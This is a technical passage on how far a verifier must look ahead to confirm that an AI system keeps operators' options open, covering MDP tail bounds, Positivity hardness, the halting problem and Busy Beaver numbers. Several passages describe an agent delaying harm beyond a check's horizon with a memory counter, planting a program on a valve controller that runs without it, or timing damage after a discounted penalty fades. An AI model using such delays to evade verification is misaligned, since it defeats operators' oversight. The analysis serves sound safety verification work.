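A search of $n-1$ steps shows whether a loss is possible, but it can badly underestimate how likely the loss is. Suppose a treated valve seizes for good once a fair coin, tossed at every step, has come up heads ten times in a row. The model needs 11 states: one for each number of consecutive heads from 0 to 9, and one for the seized valve. A 10-step search finds the path to loss. A 10-step probability check reports

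$$\left(\tfrac12\right)^{10}=\tfrac{1}{1024}\approx 0.1\%,$$

although the coin is certain to produce ten heads in a row sooner or later.

Let $E_k$ be the average number of tosses needed for $k$ heads in a row. The coin first has to produce $k-1$ in a row, which takes $E_{k-1}$ tosses on average. One more toss then either completes the run or, with probability $1/2$, sends the count back to zero:

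$$E_k=E_{k-1}+1+\tfrac12E_k,\qquad\text{so}\qquad E_k=2E_{k-1}+2=2^{k+1}-2.$$

For ten heads this gives 2,046 tosses. The check would need about 9,400 steps to report a probability of at least 99%, more than 900 times as many as it needs to show that the outcome is possible.

### A bound on the tail

The number of states and the smallest transition probability together give a horizon that always suffices. Consider first a Markov chain, where the agent's policy is fixed. Call a state undecided if it is outside $L$ but can still reach $L$. Let $m$ be the number of undecided states and $p$ the smallest positive transition probability in the model.

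From any undecided state, a shortest route into $L$ visits each undecided state at most once, so it has at most $m$ steps. The path follows this route with probability at least $p^m$. After $m$ steps, the probability that the outcome is still undecided is therefore at most $1-p^m$, and the same applies to each later block of $m$ steps. A loss after step $H$ can happen only if the outcome is still undecided at step $H$, so

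$$P_M(\infty)-P_M(H)\;\le\;\left(1-p^m\right)^{\lfloor H/m\rfloor}.$$

To keep this error below $\eta$, it is enough to examine

$$H=m\left\lceil\frac{\ln(1/\eta)}{p^m}\right\rceil$$

steps.

The bound also works for the highest probability of loss under any policy in an MDP. Some policy with one fixed action per state attains that maximum, and the bound applies to the Markov chain this policy produces. The highest probability of loss within $H$ steps under any policy is at least as large as this policy's, so adding the error bound to it gives an upper bound on the probability of ever losing options under every policy.

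A single horizon can thus work for a whole class of models if the class has an upper limit on the number of states and a lower limit on the smallest probability. But that horizon may be too long to use. With 30 undecided states, a smallest probability of 0.1 and an allowed error of 0.01, the formula gives about $1.4\times10^{32}$ steps.

*Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* notes that such an exponential bound is tight, so no general formula can do much better. Most models need far fewer steps. In interval iteration, the gap between the upper and lower values after $k$ sweeps is the probability that the outcome is still undecided. *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (2025) proves a worst-case bound on this gap and reports that most instances converged much faster than the bound guarantees. The proof assumes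 exact arithmetic, and rounding can prevent the two values from meeting.

If the agent and the operators act simultaneously, the model becomes a concurrent game, and the worst case is even worse. According to *Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Concurrent Stochastic Reachability and Safety Games* (2025), the only general guarantee for such games requires a number of iterations doubly exponential in the number of states.

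### Version B

In version B, with $p=10^{-6}$ for both seizure and replacement, the part of the loss that an $H$-step check misses is

$$P_M(\infty)-P_M(H)=\tfrac12(1-2p)^H.$$

For this to be at most 0.01, $H$ must be at least $\ln(50)/(2p)$, or about 1.96 million steps. If a step lasts an hour, that is 223 years. The general bound gives 4.6 million steps, since the model has one undecided state and a smallest probability of $10^{-6}$.

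The check examines steps in the model and doesn't have to run in real time, so a computer could cover this horizon in seconds. Simulating the treated valve would take longer, because the verifier would need many runs of 1.96 million steps each to estimate a probability.

### A discount that suffices

A discounted check can also be accurate for one model if the discount factor is close enough to 1. Let $T$ be the step at which the loss happens, with $T=\infty$ if it never does. The true probability of loss counts every run with finite $T$ as 1, while a discounted check counts it as $\gamma^T$. For any finite $T$,

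$$1-\gamma^T=(1-\gamma)\left(1+\gamma+\dots+\gamma^{T-1}\right)\le(1-\gamma)\,T.$$

Averaging over all runs gives the discount rule:

$$\Pr(T<\infty)-\mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^T\right]\;\le\;(1-\gamma)\;\mathbb{E}\left[T\cdot\mathbf{1}_{T<\infty}\right].$$

The expectation on the right assigns the value zero to runs that do not end in loss. Otherwise, it would be infinite whenever the option might survive forever.

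In version B, half of all runs end in loss, and those that do take 500,000 steps on average. The expectation is therefore 250,000. For an error of at most 0.01, the rule requires

$$1-\gamma\le\frac{0.01}{250{,}000}=4\times10^{-8},$$

so the factor must be within 4 in 100 million of 1. The rule is close to exact here, since solving for the error directly gives $4.08\times10^{-8}$. The gridworld experiments used factors such as 0.99 and 0.996.

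The next table shows what an error of 0.01 requires in three models.

| Model | Horizon needed | Horizon from the tail bound | Largest $1-\gamma$ under the discount rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A, $D=1{,}000$ | 1,000 | 1,000 | $10^{-5}$ |
| Ten heads in a row | about 9,400 | about 47,000 | $4.9\times10^{-6}$ |
| Version B, $p=10^{-6}$ | 1.96 million | 4.6 million | $4\times10^{-8}$ |

The discount rule requires an upper limit on the expected time to loss. The tail bound gives one without solving any equations, since it implies that the expected time is at most $m/p^m$. A discount factor $\gamma$ with $1-\gamma\le\eta\,p^m/m$ therefore suffices for every model with at most $m$ undecided states and no probability below $p$. The expected time can also be calculated from linear equations, but a program that can solve those can also solve for the probability of loss and needs no discount.

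A discounted check can also identify the policy most likely to cause the loss, even if it gives the wrong probability. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) defines the Blackwell discount factor of an MDP. Above this factor, every policy that is optimal with discounting also has the best long-run average reward. The paper derives an upper bound on the factor for every finite MDP. Suppose a verifier gives a reward of 1 for each step in $L$. Because a path that enters $L$ never leaves, the long-run average reward equals the probability of loss. The verifier can then use any discount factor above the bound to find a policy that maximizes this probability, and calculate the undiscounted probability for that policy alone.

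### The agent's memory

These horizons depend on the number of states, and a policy with memory increases that number. Piribauer and Baier (2020), in *On Skolem-hardness and saturation points in Markov decision processes*, define a finite-memory policy in the standard way, as one with a finite set of memory modes and a rule that updates the mode after each step. The model has to include the memory mode, so a world with $n$ states and an agent with $b$ bits of memory can give a model with $n\cdot2^b$ states.

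A few bytes are enough to defeat a look-ahead check of a single policy. Suppose an agent adds 1 to a 64-bit counter at every step and treats the valve only when the counter returns to zero. The loss then happens after more than

$$2^{64}\approx1.8\times10^{19}$$

steps, even if the reservoir itself has only a handful of states. At a billion steps a second, the counter would take 585 years to return to zero. The agent could also treat the valve at any earlier count, so a verifier that doesn't know the policy cannot choose a horizon by assuming that it will wait either a short time or a very long one.

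Checking all permitted policies removes the dependence on the agent's memory. The agent may wait $10^{19}$ steps before the treatment, but the model also contains a path on which the agent applies it at once. If any policy can lead the world into $L$, some path of at most $n-1$ steps gets there, where $n$ is the number of states of the world, excluding the agent's memory. Memory also cannot raise the highest probability of loss above what a policy with one fixed action per state can achieve, so the tail bound for all policies contains no term for the agent's memory.

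This approach can reject an agent that would never have treated the valve. The engineer can solve that by blocking the treatment with a mechanism outside the agent and removing the action from the model. The approach also assumes that the agent's memory affects the world only through its actions. If the agent can store a program on the valve's controller that later runs without the agent, the controller's memory is part of the world, and the number of possible contents of that memory multiplies $n$ again.

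### Comparing expected values at each moment

The other reading of the specification limits $\Delta_t$, the difference between the option's expected value in the baseline and its expected value on the course the system takes. The specification requires $\Delta_t\le\delta$ at every step, but because this difference can rise and fall, the bound can fail at one step and hold at all others.

Suppose both courses follow the same known policy, such as doing nothing, after one differing action. Let the matrix $M$ contain the transition probabilities, with one column for each present state. If the vector $\mu$ lists the probabilities of being in each state now, $M^t\mu$ lists them after $t$ steps. With $\mu'$ for the baseline, $\mu$ for the system and $v$ for the option's value in each state,

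$$\Delta_t=v^{\top}M^t(\mu'-\mu).$$

*Model Checking Markov Chains as Distribution Transformers* (Aghamov, Baier and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this kind of question with a weather forecast. Given today's conditions, will there ever be a day when the chance of rain is below 50%? This question is about the probabilities at a given time, whereas reachability is about what happens along each path.

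By the Cayley–Hamilton theorem, a matrix with $n$ rows satisfies a polynomial equation of degree $n$. It follows that each value of $\Delta_t$ is a fixed combination of the $n$ values before it. A sequence with this property is a linear recurrence sequence:

$$u_{t+k}=a_1u_{t+k-1}+a_2u_{t+k-2}+\dots+a_ku_t.$$

The number $k$ is its order. The Fibonacci numbers, for example, have order 2 because each is the sum of the previous two. The sequence $u_t=\delta-\Delta_t$ is also a linear recurrence sequence, and the specification holds exactly when $u_t\ge0$ for every $t$.

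The Positivity problem is to decide whether a given linear recurrence sequence ever becomes negative, and the related Skolem problem is to decide whether it ever equals zero. An algorithm for Positivity would also solve Skolem. Nobody has found an algorithm that solves either problem for all sequences, or proved that none exists. Every finite model still has a sufficient horizon for checking $\Delta_t\le\delta$, because any violation has a first occurrence, but no general way to compute that horizon is known.

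### A limit equal to the threshold

In most models, the rate of convergence supplies the missing horizon. An ergodic chain is one in which, for some number of steps $N$, the path can get from any state to any other in exactly $N$ steps. The probabilities in such a chain converge to the same limit from every starting point. For suitable constants $C$ and $\rho<1$,

$$|\Delta_t-\Delta_\infty|\le C\rho^t,$$

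where $\Delta_\infty$ is the limit. If the limit is below $\delta$, no violation can occur once $C\rho^t$ is smaller than $\delta-\Delta_\infty$, so the verifier needs to check only about

$$\frac{\ln\bigl(C/(\delta-\Delta_\infty)\bigr)}{\ln(1/\rho)}$$

steps. With $C=1$, $\rho=0.99$ and a gap of 0.01, that is about 460 steps. A gap of 0.0001 requires about 920. If the limit is above $\delta$, the system eventually violates the specification, and the verifier can reject it.

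Chains that are not ergodic need only a small change to the method. Aghamov and colleagues proved that the state probabilities of any finite Markov chain approach a cycle with a fixed period. For a machine that is out of service one week in ten, the verifier can split the weeks into ten sequences, each made up of every tenth week. Each sequence converges, so the verifier can check it separately.

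The remaining case is a limit exactly equal to $\delta$. Chatterjee and Doyen also noted that threshold questions of this kind are hard only in this case. Equality can arise naturally. In an ergodic model, the effect of a single action fades completely, so $\Delta_\infty=0$. If a specifier sets $\delta=0$ to require that the system never be worse than the baseline, the limit equals the threshold.

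Vahanwala (2023), in *Skolem and Positivity Completeness of Ergodic Markov Chains*, proved that this case is as hard as the Positivity problem itself. He showed how to turn any linear recurrence sequence $u_t$ of order $k$ into an ergodic chain with $k+1$ states. The transition matrix is a sum $M=S+D$. Every entry of $S$ is $1/(k+1)$, so $S$ alone would make all states equally likely after one step. The matrix $D$ adds a small disturbance, and the construction ensures that $SD=DS=0$. Multiplying out then gives

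$$M^t=(S+D)^t=S+D^t.$$

For one chosen pair of states, the probability of being in the first state $t$ steps after starting in the second is

$$\frac{1}{k+1}+\frac{\eta\,u_t}{\rho^t},$$

where $\eta$ and $\rho$ are now positive constants of the construction. This probability falls below its limit $1/(k+1)$ exactly when $u_t$ is negative. An algorithm for the threshold question would therefore solve Positivity, and by Cayley–Hamilton an algorithm for Positivity would answer the threshold question. An earlier reduction had needed chains of $4k+5$ states that were not ergodic, which left open whether the better-behaved chains were easier.

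The difficulty comes from how closely fractions can approximate certain irrational numbers. Consider the sequence

$$u_t=t\,(1-\cos t\theta)-r\sin t\theta,$$

which has order 6. It is negative when the angle $t\theta$ is slightly more than a whole number of turns, by an amount $d$ with $\tan(d/2)<r/t$. For large $t$, this means that $\theta/2\pi$ exceeds some fraction with denominator $t$ by less than about $r/(\pi t^2)$. Deciding Positivity for every $r$ would reveal how good such approximations can get. Akshay, Bazille and colleagues (2024), in *On Robustness for the Skolem, Positivity and Ultimate Positivity Problems*, explained that for most of the numbers concerned, mathematicians do not know the answer.

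A verifier can avoid the problem by allowing a small tolerance $\eta$. It checks every step until the remaining fluctuation around the limit is at most $\eta$. If it has found no violation and the limit is at most $\delta$, then $\Delta_t\le\delta+\eta$ holds for every $t$. For some models, it may also prove the exact claim by finding a set of probability distributions that the chain never leaves.

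### Cases with an exact answer

Positivity is decidable for sequences of order up to 5. *Positivity of arbitrary-order P-recursive sequences with a unique dominant root* (2026) reports that it is decidable up to order 9 for simple sequences, whose characteristic polynomial has no repeated roots. Subtracting the limit from a probability in an ergodic chain lowers the order by one, so the equality case is decidable for every ergodic chain with up to six states. With seven states, Vahanwala's construction covers order 6, where a solution would require a breakthrough in number theory.

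It is easier to check the weaker requirement that the sequence be non-negative from some point on, which would allow a system to be worse than the baseline for a limited time. Ouaknine and Worrell proved that this problem, called Ultimate Positivity, is decidable for simple sequences of every order. Aghamov and colleagues treated more complicated requirements, such as a limit on how often an expected value may fall below a threshold. They can decide all of these if the chain has at most three non-zero eigenvalues of size below 1, counting repetitions. The eigenvalues measure how quickly different disturbances die out.

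Recent papers have extended these results without settling the general case. *Positivity Proofs for Linear Recurrences with Several Dominant Eigenvalues* (2025) reports that Positivity is decidable up to order 11 for integer sequences that also produce only integers when run backwards, and up to order 17 if they are also simple. For Skolem, *On the Subspace Orbit Problem and the Simultaneous Skolem Problem* (2026) notes that a fast randomized algorithm solves order 4 for rational numbers but that order 5 remains open. *Positivity Proofs for Third-Order Holonomic Sequences via Differences Scaled by Rational Functions* (2026) describes the general Skolem problem as open after almost 90 years.

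Luca, Ouaknine and Worrell (2026), in *Conjectural Decidability of the Skolem Problem*, proposed what amounts to a horizon for Skolem. After excluding sequences whose zeros can repeat periodically, they conjectured that any zero occurs before step

$$\exp\bigl(\exp(10\,A\ln A)\bigr),$$

where $A$ is the largest of the order, the coefficients and the starting values in absolute terms, and must itself be large enough. They showed that this would follow from a stronger form of Cramér's conjecture about gaps between prime numbers. Without any conjecture, they proved that the steps at which later zeros could occur are extremely sparse among the whole numbers.

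With $A=12$, the proposed horizon has roughly $10^{129}$ digits, so it is too large to use as a look-ahead limit. *Twisted Rational Zeros and Local-Global Principles for Linear Recurrence Sequences* (2026) calls the resulting algorithm impractical and says that its termination and correctness both depend on the conjecture. The algorithm also would not determine whether $\Delta_t\le\delta$, because a sequence can change sign without ever being exactly zero.

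Uncertainty about the starting point makes the problem easier only in some cases. Akshay and colleagues asked whether a sequence stays non-negative from every starting point in a neighbourhood of a given one. The problem is still hard when the engineer specifies the size of the neighbourhood, but an algorithm can always decide whether some neighbourhood works, however small. A positive answer means that the specification still holds if the errors in the starting values are small enough, but the error in a real measurement may be too large.

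### What the hardness results cover

Vahanwala's theorem applies to $\Delta_t$ if the option's value can be any function of the state. For example, the option may be available only while the system is in one particular state, with no time allowed for getting there. If the baseline always keeps that option open, requiring $\Delta_t\le1-\tfrac{1}{k+1}$ is the same as requiring the probability in his construction never to fall below its limit.

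The theorem does not prove that relative reachability is equally hard to check. In an ergodic chain, every state remains reachable from every other, so undiscounted reachability is always 1 and the relative reachability penalty is zero. With a reachability discount or a short valuation horizon, the values would differ between states, but they would be determined by the chain's transitions, whereas in Vahanwala's argument they can be chosen freely.

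Piribauer and Baier (2024) proved in *Positivity-hardness results on Markov decision processes* that several other questions about MDPs, though not relative reachability, are at least as hard as Positivity. One that matters for options involves a reserve, such as stored energy, that each action can increase or decrease by a whole number. Deciding whether the best achievable probability of never running out exceeds a given threshold is Positivity-hard, even though the MDP has finitely many states. The reserve has no upper limit, so the pair of state and reserve can take infinitely many values, and the bound of $n-1$ steps no longer applies.

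## Recognising models for which no sufficient horizon can be computed

A computer with unlimited memory, like an unlimited reserve, gives a model infinitely many states, so the horizon of $n-1$ steps does not apply. A program can compute a different sufficient horizon for some infinite models, but there is no general method for computing one for models that can run arbitrary programs.

Such models appear in AI theory. For example, Hutter designed AIXI for environments that can run any program. An AI agent that writes and executes code also needs a world model that covers what the code might do.

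### A valve that depends on a program

Suppose the controller of a treated valve runs a program, and the valve seizes permanently if the program ever halts. Until then, the operators can drain the reservoir in one step. If everyone waits, the operators lose that option exactly when the program halts.

Each model of this kind has a sufficient onset horizon, which is the step at which the program halts, or zero if it never does. But no algorithm can compute a sufficient horizon $H$ for every program. If one could, a verifier could run any program for $H$ steps and, if it was still running, conclude that it would never halt. This would solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved unsolvable in 1936.

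The proof is by contradiction. Suppose every program has a number, and a program $A$ can always determine whether program $n$ halts when its input is $n$. A program $B$ could then run $A$ on its own input, and run forever if $A$ returns "halts" or halt if $A$ returns "runs forever". When $B$ receives its own number as input, it does the opposite of what $A$ predicts, which contradicts the assumption that $A$ is always right.

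In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) applied the same reduction to an AI assistant that submits programs to a gatekeeper. The program opens a safe once it solves a puzzle, so it is harmless only if the puzzle has no solution. He credits the construction to a 2021 paper by Alfonseca and colleagues.

Accepting a small error does not avoid the problem. The probability of loss here is either 0 or 1, so a horizon that is accurate to within any $\eta<1$ must include the halting step. Nor does a discount factor help. If a factor $\gamma$ were accurate to within $\eta$, any program that halts at step $D$ would satisfy

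$$1-\gamma^D\le\eta,\qquad\text{so}\qquad D\le\frac{\ln\bigl(1/(1-\eta)\bigr)}{\ln(1/\gamma)}.$$

An algorithm that computed a sufficient discount factor for every program would therefore also give a sufficient horizon.

For a single program, some number is the right horizon, and a trivial algorithm could print it, but the engineer still needs a proof that the number is right. Suppose the controller tests the even numbers from 4 upwards and halts if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, unproved since 1742, is that no such number exists. If it is true, a horizon of zero suffices. Pérez-Acle ran this search for up to a million steps, and it passed a bounded test at every length. A program based on the false conjecture that every square is below one million failed the same test at step 1,001.

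### Busy Beaver numbers

Even very simple controllers can require enormous horizons. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, following a fixed table of rules. Consider the machines with $n$ internal states and two symbols that eventually halt when started on a tape of zeros. The Busy Beaver number $S(n)$ is the largest number of steps any of them takes before halting. An internal state is part of the rule table, while a state of the world model also records what is on the tape. $S(n)$ is the smallest horizon that works for every valve whose controller is a two-symbol machine with $n$ internal states.

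The first four values are 1, 6, 21 and 107. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025), in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, proved that

$$S(5)=47{,}176{,}870.$$

"Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value" uses Coq, a program that checks every step of a proof, to settle whether each of 181,385,789 machines halts. If a step lasts an hour, the slowest five-state controller that ever halts runs for about 5,400 years before it halts and its valve seizes.

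A controller with six internal states has only 12 rules, one for each combination of state and symbol. According to Quanta Magazine (2025), a lower bound on $S(6)$ from 2022 already had more digits than there are atoms in the universe. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* gives the latest record, which a contributor known as mxdys found in June 2025:

$$S(6)>10\uparrow\uparrow10\uparrow\uparrow10\uparrow\uparrow8.10.$$

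Here $10\uparrow\uparrow b$ is a tower of $b$ tens, each the exponent of the one below, and the notation is extended to fractional $b$. The last tower in the formula has just over eight tens. Its value is the height of the middle tower, whose value is the height of the first.

The exact value of $S(6)$ may be too hard to determine. At the end of October 2026, mxdys's list still contained 1,303 unclassified six-state machines, or 608 after merging equivalent ones. One difficult machine, Antihydra, poses a problem similar to the Collatz conjecture, which is that repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing each odd number $x$ with $3x+1$ always leads to 1 eventually.

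*The Busy Beaver Frontier* (Aaronson, 2020) gives proofs that $S(n)$ eventually outgrows every computable function and that any sound mathematical theory can prove only finitely many values of $S(n)$. Blanchard and colleagues describe a machine with 748 internal states that searches for a contradiction in ZF, a standard set of axioms for mathematics. If ZF is consistent, a valve controlled by this machine never seizes, so a horizon of zero suffices, but ZF cannot prove this. Similar machines with 636 and 432 internal states have not yet been verified. For the weaker axioms of Peano arithmetic, BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026) reports a machine with 372 internal states.

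### The corridor

A seized valve is visible, so an engineer who runs the model for long enough will detect the loss. Running the model can likewise reveal a violation of any rule against a forbidden act, though no amount of running can prove compliance. Preserving an option is a harder requirement because *some* path must lead to the goal from *every* state that the system can reach. Even after the option is lost, the engineer may be unable to tell, because they cannot rule out a path to the goal that is longer than any they have checked.

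In one example, an agent walks down an endless corridor with doors numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. At each door, it can walk on or go through, but it can never turn back. Behind door $n$, a computer runs a fixed program $p$ on input $n$. If the program halts, an exit opens; otherwise the agent waits forever. The option of reaching an exit stays open whatever the agent does if and only if $p$ halts on every input.

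No procedure can confirm that the option is safe in every case where it is. For any program $M$, let $p$ be the program that, on input $n$, runs $M$ for $n$ steps, then loops forever if $M$ has halted and halts otherwise. If $M$ never halts, $p$ halts on every input, so every door leads to an exit. If $M$ halts after 50 steps, doors 1 to 49 lead to an exit, but every door from 50 onwards is a trap. A proof that the option always stays open would therefore prove that $M$ never halts, and no procedure can confirm this for every program that never halts.

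No procedure can confirm every loss either. This time, let $p$ ignore its input, run $M$ and halt when $M$ halts. If $M$ never halts, every door is a trap, and if it does halt, every door leads out. A proof that the agent can lose the option would again prove that $M$ never halts. If a procedure could confirm the loss for every $M$ that never halts, a verifier could solve the halting problem by running that procedure alongside $M$ until it confirms a loss or $M$ halts.

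For the valve, a valuation horizon of one step is enough, but nobody can compute the onset horizon in general. The second corridor needs only a short onset horizon, because any possible loss can happen at the first door, but nobody can compute its valuation horizon. Some corridors have no sufficient valuation horizon. For example, if the program behind door $n$ always takes $n$ steps, every door leads out, but a verifier that allows $h$ steps will classify every door numbered above $h$ as a trap.

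In an infinite model, an option can also fade without ever being lost. Suppose the operators have one attempt to open a valve, and each treatment halves the chance that it succeeds. After $k$ treatments the chance is at most $2^{-k}$ but still positive, so the path never enters $L$. To detect this decline, the specifier has to set a minimum for $V_G(s)$.

### What evidence can confirm

The two programs in the corridor come from Pérez-Acle's proof about response, his name for the requirement that a program eventually answer every request. He asked which requirements a gatekeeper can confirm with finite, machine-checkable evidence. The first three rows of the table give his results, and the last row follows from the corridor.

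| Requirement | Can evidence confirm every violation? | Can evidence confirm every case of compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform a forbidden act | Yes | No |
| Publish the same output whichever of two secrets is true | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |
| Keep an option open | No | No |

Pérez-Acle also proved that the second and third requirements are one level above the first in the arithmetical hierarchy, which ranks questions by how many times "for every" and "there is" alternate. Even a verifier that could solve the halting problem could not decide those two requirements in general. The same holds for keeping an option open, as the corridor shows, because any algorithm that decided this requirement could also decide whether a program answers every request.

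Busy Beaver numbers have a counterpart at this higher level. Suppose a valve opens only while its controller is in one chosen internal state, so the operators lose the option of opening it after the controller's last visit to that state. The Beeping Busy Beaver number $BBB(n)$ is the latest step at which this last visit can occur, among all machines with $n$ internal states that visit the chosen state only finitely often. Aaronson, in *Striking new Beeping Busy Beaver champion*, explains that these numbers cannot be computed even with access to the ordinary Busy Beaver numbers. Drozd (2025), in *BBB(3, 3) > 10 ↑↑ 6*, notes that halting makes all internal states unreachable, whereas a last visit makes only some of them unreachable.

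The difference is already large for machines with four or five states. BusyBeaverWiki's *Beeping Busy Beaver* gives $BBB(4)=32{,}779{,}478$, compared with $S(4)=107$. $BBB(5)$ exceeds $10^{14{,}006}$, while $S(5)$ is about 47 million.

A verifier can still certify many useful programs despite these results. The verifier for Linux kernel extensions, for example, admits only programs that it can prove safe. But every sound method of certifying that a program never performs a forbidden act fails to certify some safe programs. Pérez-Acle showed this with a program that searches for a certificate of its own safety and performs the forbidden act if it finds one. A sound method can never issue that certificate, so the program never performs the act and is safe but uncertified. The program is about as long as the method's own code.

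### A limit on running time

Restricting these questions to the first $T$ steps makes them all decidable, because a verifier can run the program for $T$ steps. Pérez-Acle proved that no method of reading the code is both much faster and always right. For any verifier, there is a short program that runs the verifier on the program's own code, then performs the forbidden act if the verdict is "safe" and stops otherwise. The verdict is wrong if it arrives early enough for the program to act within the $T$ steps. A verifier that never errs must therefore spend about $T$ steps on this program, up to a constant factor on standard machine models.

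He demonstrated this with eight verifiers and budgets from 8 to 1,024 steps, testing each verifier on programs built to make it fail. The verifier that ran the program for the whole budget was always right and took $T+1$ steps. The other seven, including one that ran the program for half the budget, were wrong at every budget. The programs that made them fail were only a few hundred characters long.

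The budget also narrows the claim to losses within $T$ steps. Operators can enforce the budget by switching off the agent's software at step $T$, but this does not limit effects that continue afterwards. For example, a treated valve may keep corroding.

### Between finite models and arbitrary programs

Many infinite models are simpler than a general-purpose computer. If the verifier can search all paths of a given length and recognise the states in $L$, then a sufficient horizon is computable exactly when it is decidable whether a loss is possible. Given an algorithm for the horizon, the verifier can decide the question by searching that far. Given a way to decide the question, it can set the horizon to zero when no loss is possible, and otherwise search longer and longer paths until it finds a loss and use that path's length. A horizon found this second way doesn't help with the decision,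 because the verifier has already made it.

The table gives the worst case for several kinds of model.

| Model | Can a verifier decide whether any loss is possible? | How far it may have to look | Can it decide whether the highest probability of loss exceeds a limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite MDP | Yes | $n-1$ steps | Yes |
| Partially observable MDP | Yes | $n-1$ steps | No |
| Timed automaton | Yes | Exponential in the number of clocks | Basic version has no probabilities |
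| Recursive MDP | Yes | Exponential in the size of the model | No |
| Petri net | Yes | Can grow like the Ackermann function | Basic version has no probabilities |
| Arbitrary programs | No | No computable limit | No |

In a partially observable MDP, the agent receives clues about the state but may not know it exactly. This does not affect whether a loss is possible, because an agent that cannot see the state may still happen to choose the actions that lead to $L$. But it can affect the probability of loss. Piribauer and Baier list partially observable and recursive MDPs among the models for which infinite-horizon verification typically becomes undecidable. Some questions about finite MDPs are also hard, such as those equivalent to the Positivity problem, but nobody has proved those undecidable.

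Madani, Hanks and Condon showed that no algorithm can approximate the highest probability of reaching a target in every partially observable MDP. It follows that no algorithm can always compute a horizon that makes the remaining error small, because a program could then approximate the probability by calculating it for that number of steps. A verifier can still get an upper bound on the probability of loss by assuming that the agent sees the full state and solving the resulting ordinary MDP, since extra information never lowers the highest probability of loss that an agent can achieve.

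A recursive MDP has procedures that can call one another or themselves, with no limit on the number of unfinished calls. Losses in such a model can come late even if its description is short. Suppose the first procedure takes one step, and each later procedure calls the previous one twice. Procedure 31 then takes at least $2^{30}$ steps, more than a billion, and the valve could seize when that procedure finishes.

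Timed automata have clocks that can take any real value, which gives them infinitely many states. Their rules compare clocks only with whole numbers. Alur and Dill showed that a verifier can therefore group clock readings with the same whole-number parts and the same order of fractional parts. With one clock and no number above 1,000 in the rules, there are 2,002 groups: the whole numbers from 0 to 1,000, the 1,000 intervals between them, and everything above 1,000. The grouped model is finite, so the backward and forward graph searches work on it.

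A Petri net represents a system by tokens in a set of places, such as spare parts in storerooms. Each transition removes tokens from some places and adds tokens to others, and the number of tokens may have no upper limit. A set of token distributions is a home space if the system can reach it from every distribution that can arise. So the option of reaching the goal always stays open exactly when the goal is a home space. *Semiflows, Home Spaces, and Home States* (2025) points out that a transition is live (it can always occur again later) exactly when the distributions that permit it form a home space.

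*On the Home-Space Problem for Petri Nets and its Ackermannian Complexity* (2022) proves that a program can decide whether a set with a simple arithmetical description is a home space. But the problem is Ackermann-complete, as is reachability in Petri nets. The Ackermann function's values at 1, 2 and 3 are 3, 7 and 61, and its value at 4 is a power tower of seven twos, minus 3. Sufficient horizons must be able to grow at a comparable rate, because otherwise searching up to the horizon would solve the problem faster than the complexity result allows.

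Petri nets stay decidable because a transition cannot test whether a place is empty. Minsky proved in 1961 that two unlimited counters with such a test can simulate any program. A model with two unlimited storerooms may therefore have no computable horizon if an engineer gives each a rule such as "order more parts when the storeroom is empty".

### Why finite memory is not enough

In principle, the halting problem does not prevent us from computing a sufficient horizon for a real computer, because its memory is finite. A deterministic program that uses at most $m$ bits has at most $2^m$ configurations, so a horizon of $2^m$ steps is always enough. This bound is practical only for small devices. For a closed system with 16 bits of memory, the horizon is only 65,536 steps, but for one with 300 bits (less than 40 bytes), it is about $2\times10^{90}$ steps.

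Pérez-Acle replied that a finite check need not be feasible. He proved that a verifier that is always right about programs using $m$ bits must use more than about $m$ bits, apart from an allowance for the length of its own code. He also gave a lower bound of about $2^m$ steps for verifiers that must be right about every program run for $2^m$ steps, including programs that use more than $m$ bits. This time bound does not rule out a faster method for programs confined to $m$ bits.

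But nobody has found a fast method for such programs. *Decidability Issues for Petri Nets* (2024) lists liveness as PSPACE-complete for 1-safe nets, where each place holds at most one token. A 1-safe net with $k$ places has at most $2^k$ token distributions, so it is also a finite system with a short description. All known algorithms for PSPACE-complete problems take exponential time in the worst case. The engineer can avoid long running times by keeping the memory small, but $m$ must count everything the program can write to, including any other machine it can reach.

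### How rare late violations are

Another objection is that programs with very late effects are unusual, and Pérez-Acle's largest simulation supports this. He generated 2.2 million random programs, 200,000 at each of 11 lengths from 4 to 24 instructions, and tested them at horizons of up to 4,096 steps. He found that 1.6% were unsafe. An 8-step test missed none of the unsafe programs with 4 instructions but missed 30.2% of those with 24. A 32-step test missed 0.2% of the unsafe 24-instruction programs, and tests of 128 steps or more missed no unsafe programs of any length. He concluded that the obstacle is "adversarial, not typical".

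Two features of the simulation probably made late violations rarer than they are in ordinary software. First, the programs could use only the constants 0 to 7. Pérez-Acle's example of a delayed program counts down from $d$ and acts at step $2d+3$, which is at most 17 for those constants but about two million if $d$ is a million. Second, he excluded programs whose status his methods could not determine, and these may include the ones that act latest.

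Longer horizons did not stop the test for leaked secrets from wrongly rejecting some compliant programs. At every horizon from 64 steps up, it rejected between 0.03% and 0.37% of the compliant programs, depending on their length. The examined cases all published the same endless sequence for both secrets but at different speeds, so the outputs differed whenever the test stopped. A verifier that compares a system with its baseline step by step can make the same mistake when an action only changes the timing of a recurring event.

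Developers and AI agents do not choose programs at random, so late violations may be common among the programs they choose even if they are rare among random ones. An agent with a discounted penalty gains by causing damage after the escape delay. If developers discard every design that fails an $H$-step test, the harmful designs that remain are those that fail later. A verifier facing this kind of selection cannot rely on how often late effects occur in a random sample.

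The five-state Busy Beaver proof gives better evidence that hard cases are rare, at least for very small programs, because it leaves no machine unresolved. Automated methods settled all but 13 of the 181,385,789 machines. Almost all of these methods look for a set of configurations that the machine can never leave and in which it never halts. The remaining 13 needed individual proofs. One of them, Skelet #1, starts to repeat itself only after more than $5.41\times10^{51}$ steps, so no step-by-step simulation could have shown that it runs forever.

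## Proving a bound on the tail

Most of the methods that settled whether the five-state Busy Beaver machines halt work by finding a set of configurations that the machine can't leave. An engineer can prove that an option stays open in much the same way. The proof covers one step from any state in the set, and induction extends it to every later step, so the engineer doesn't have to choose a horizon.

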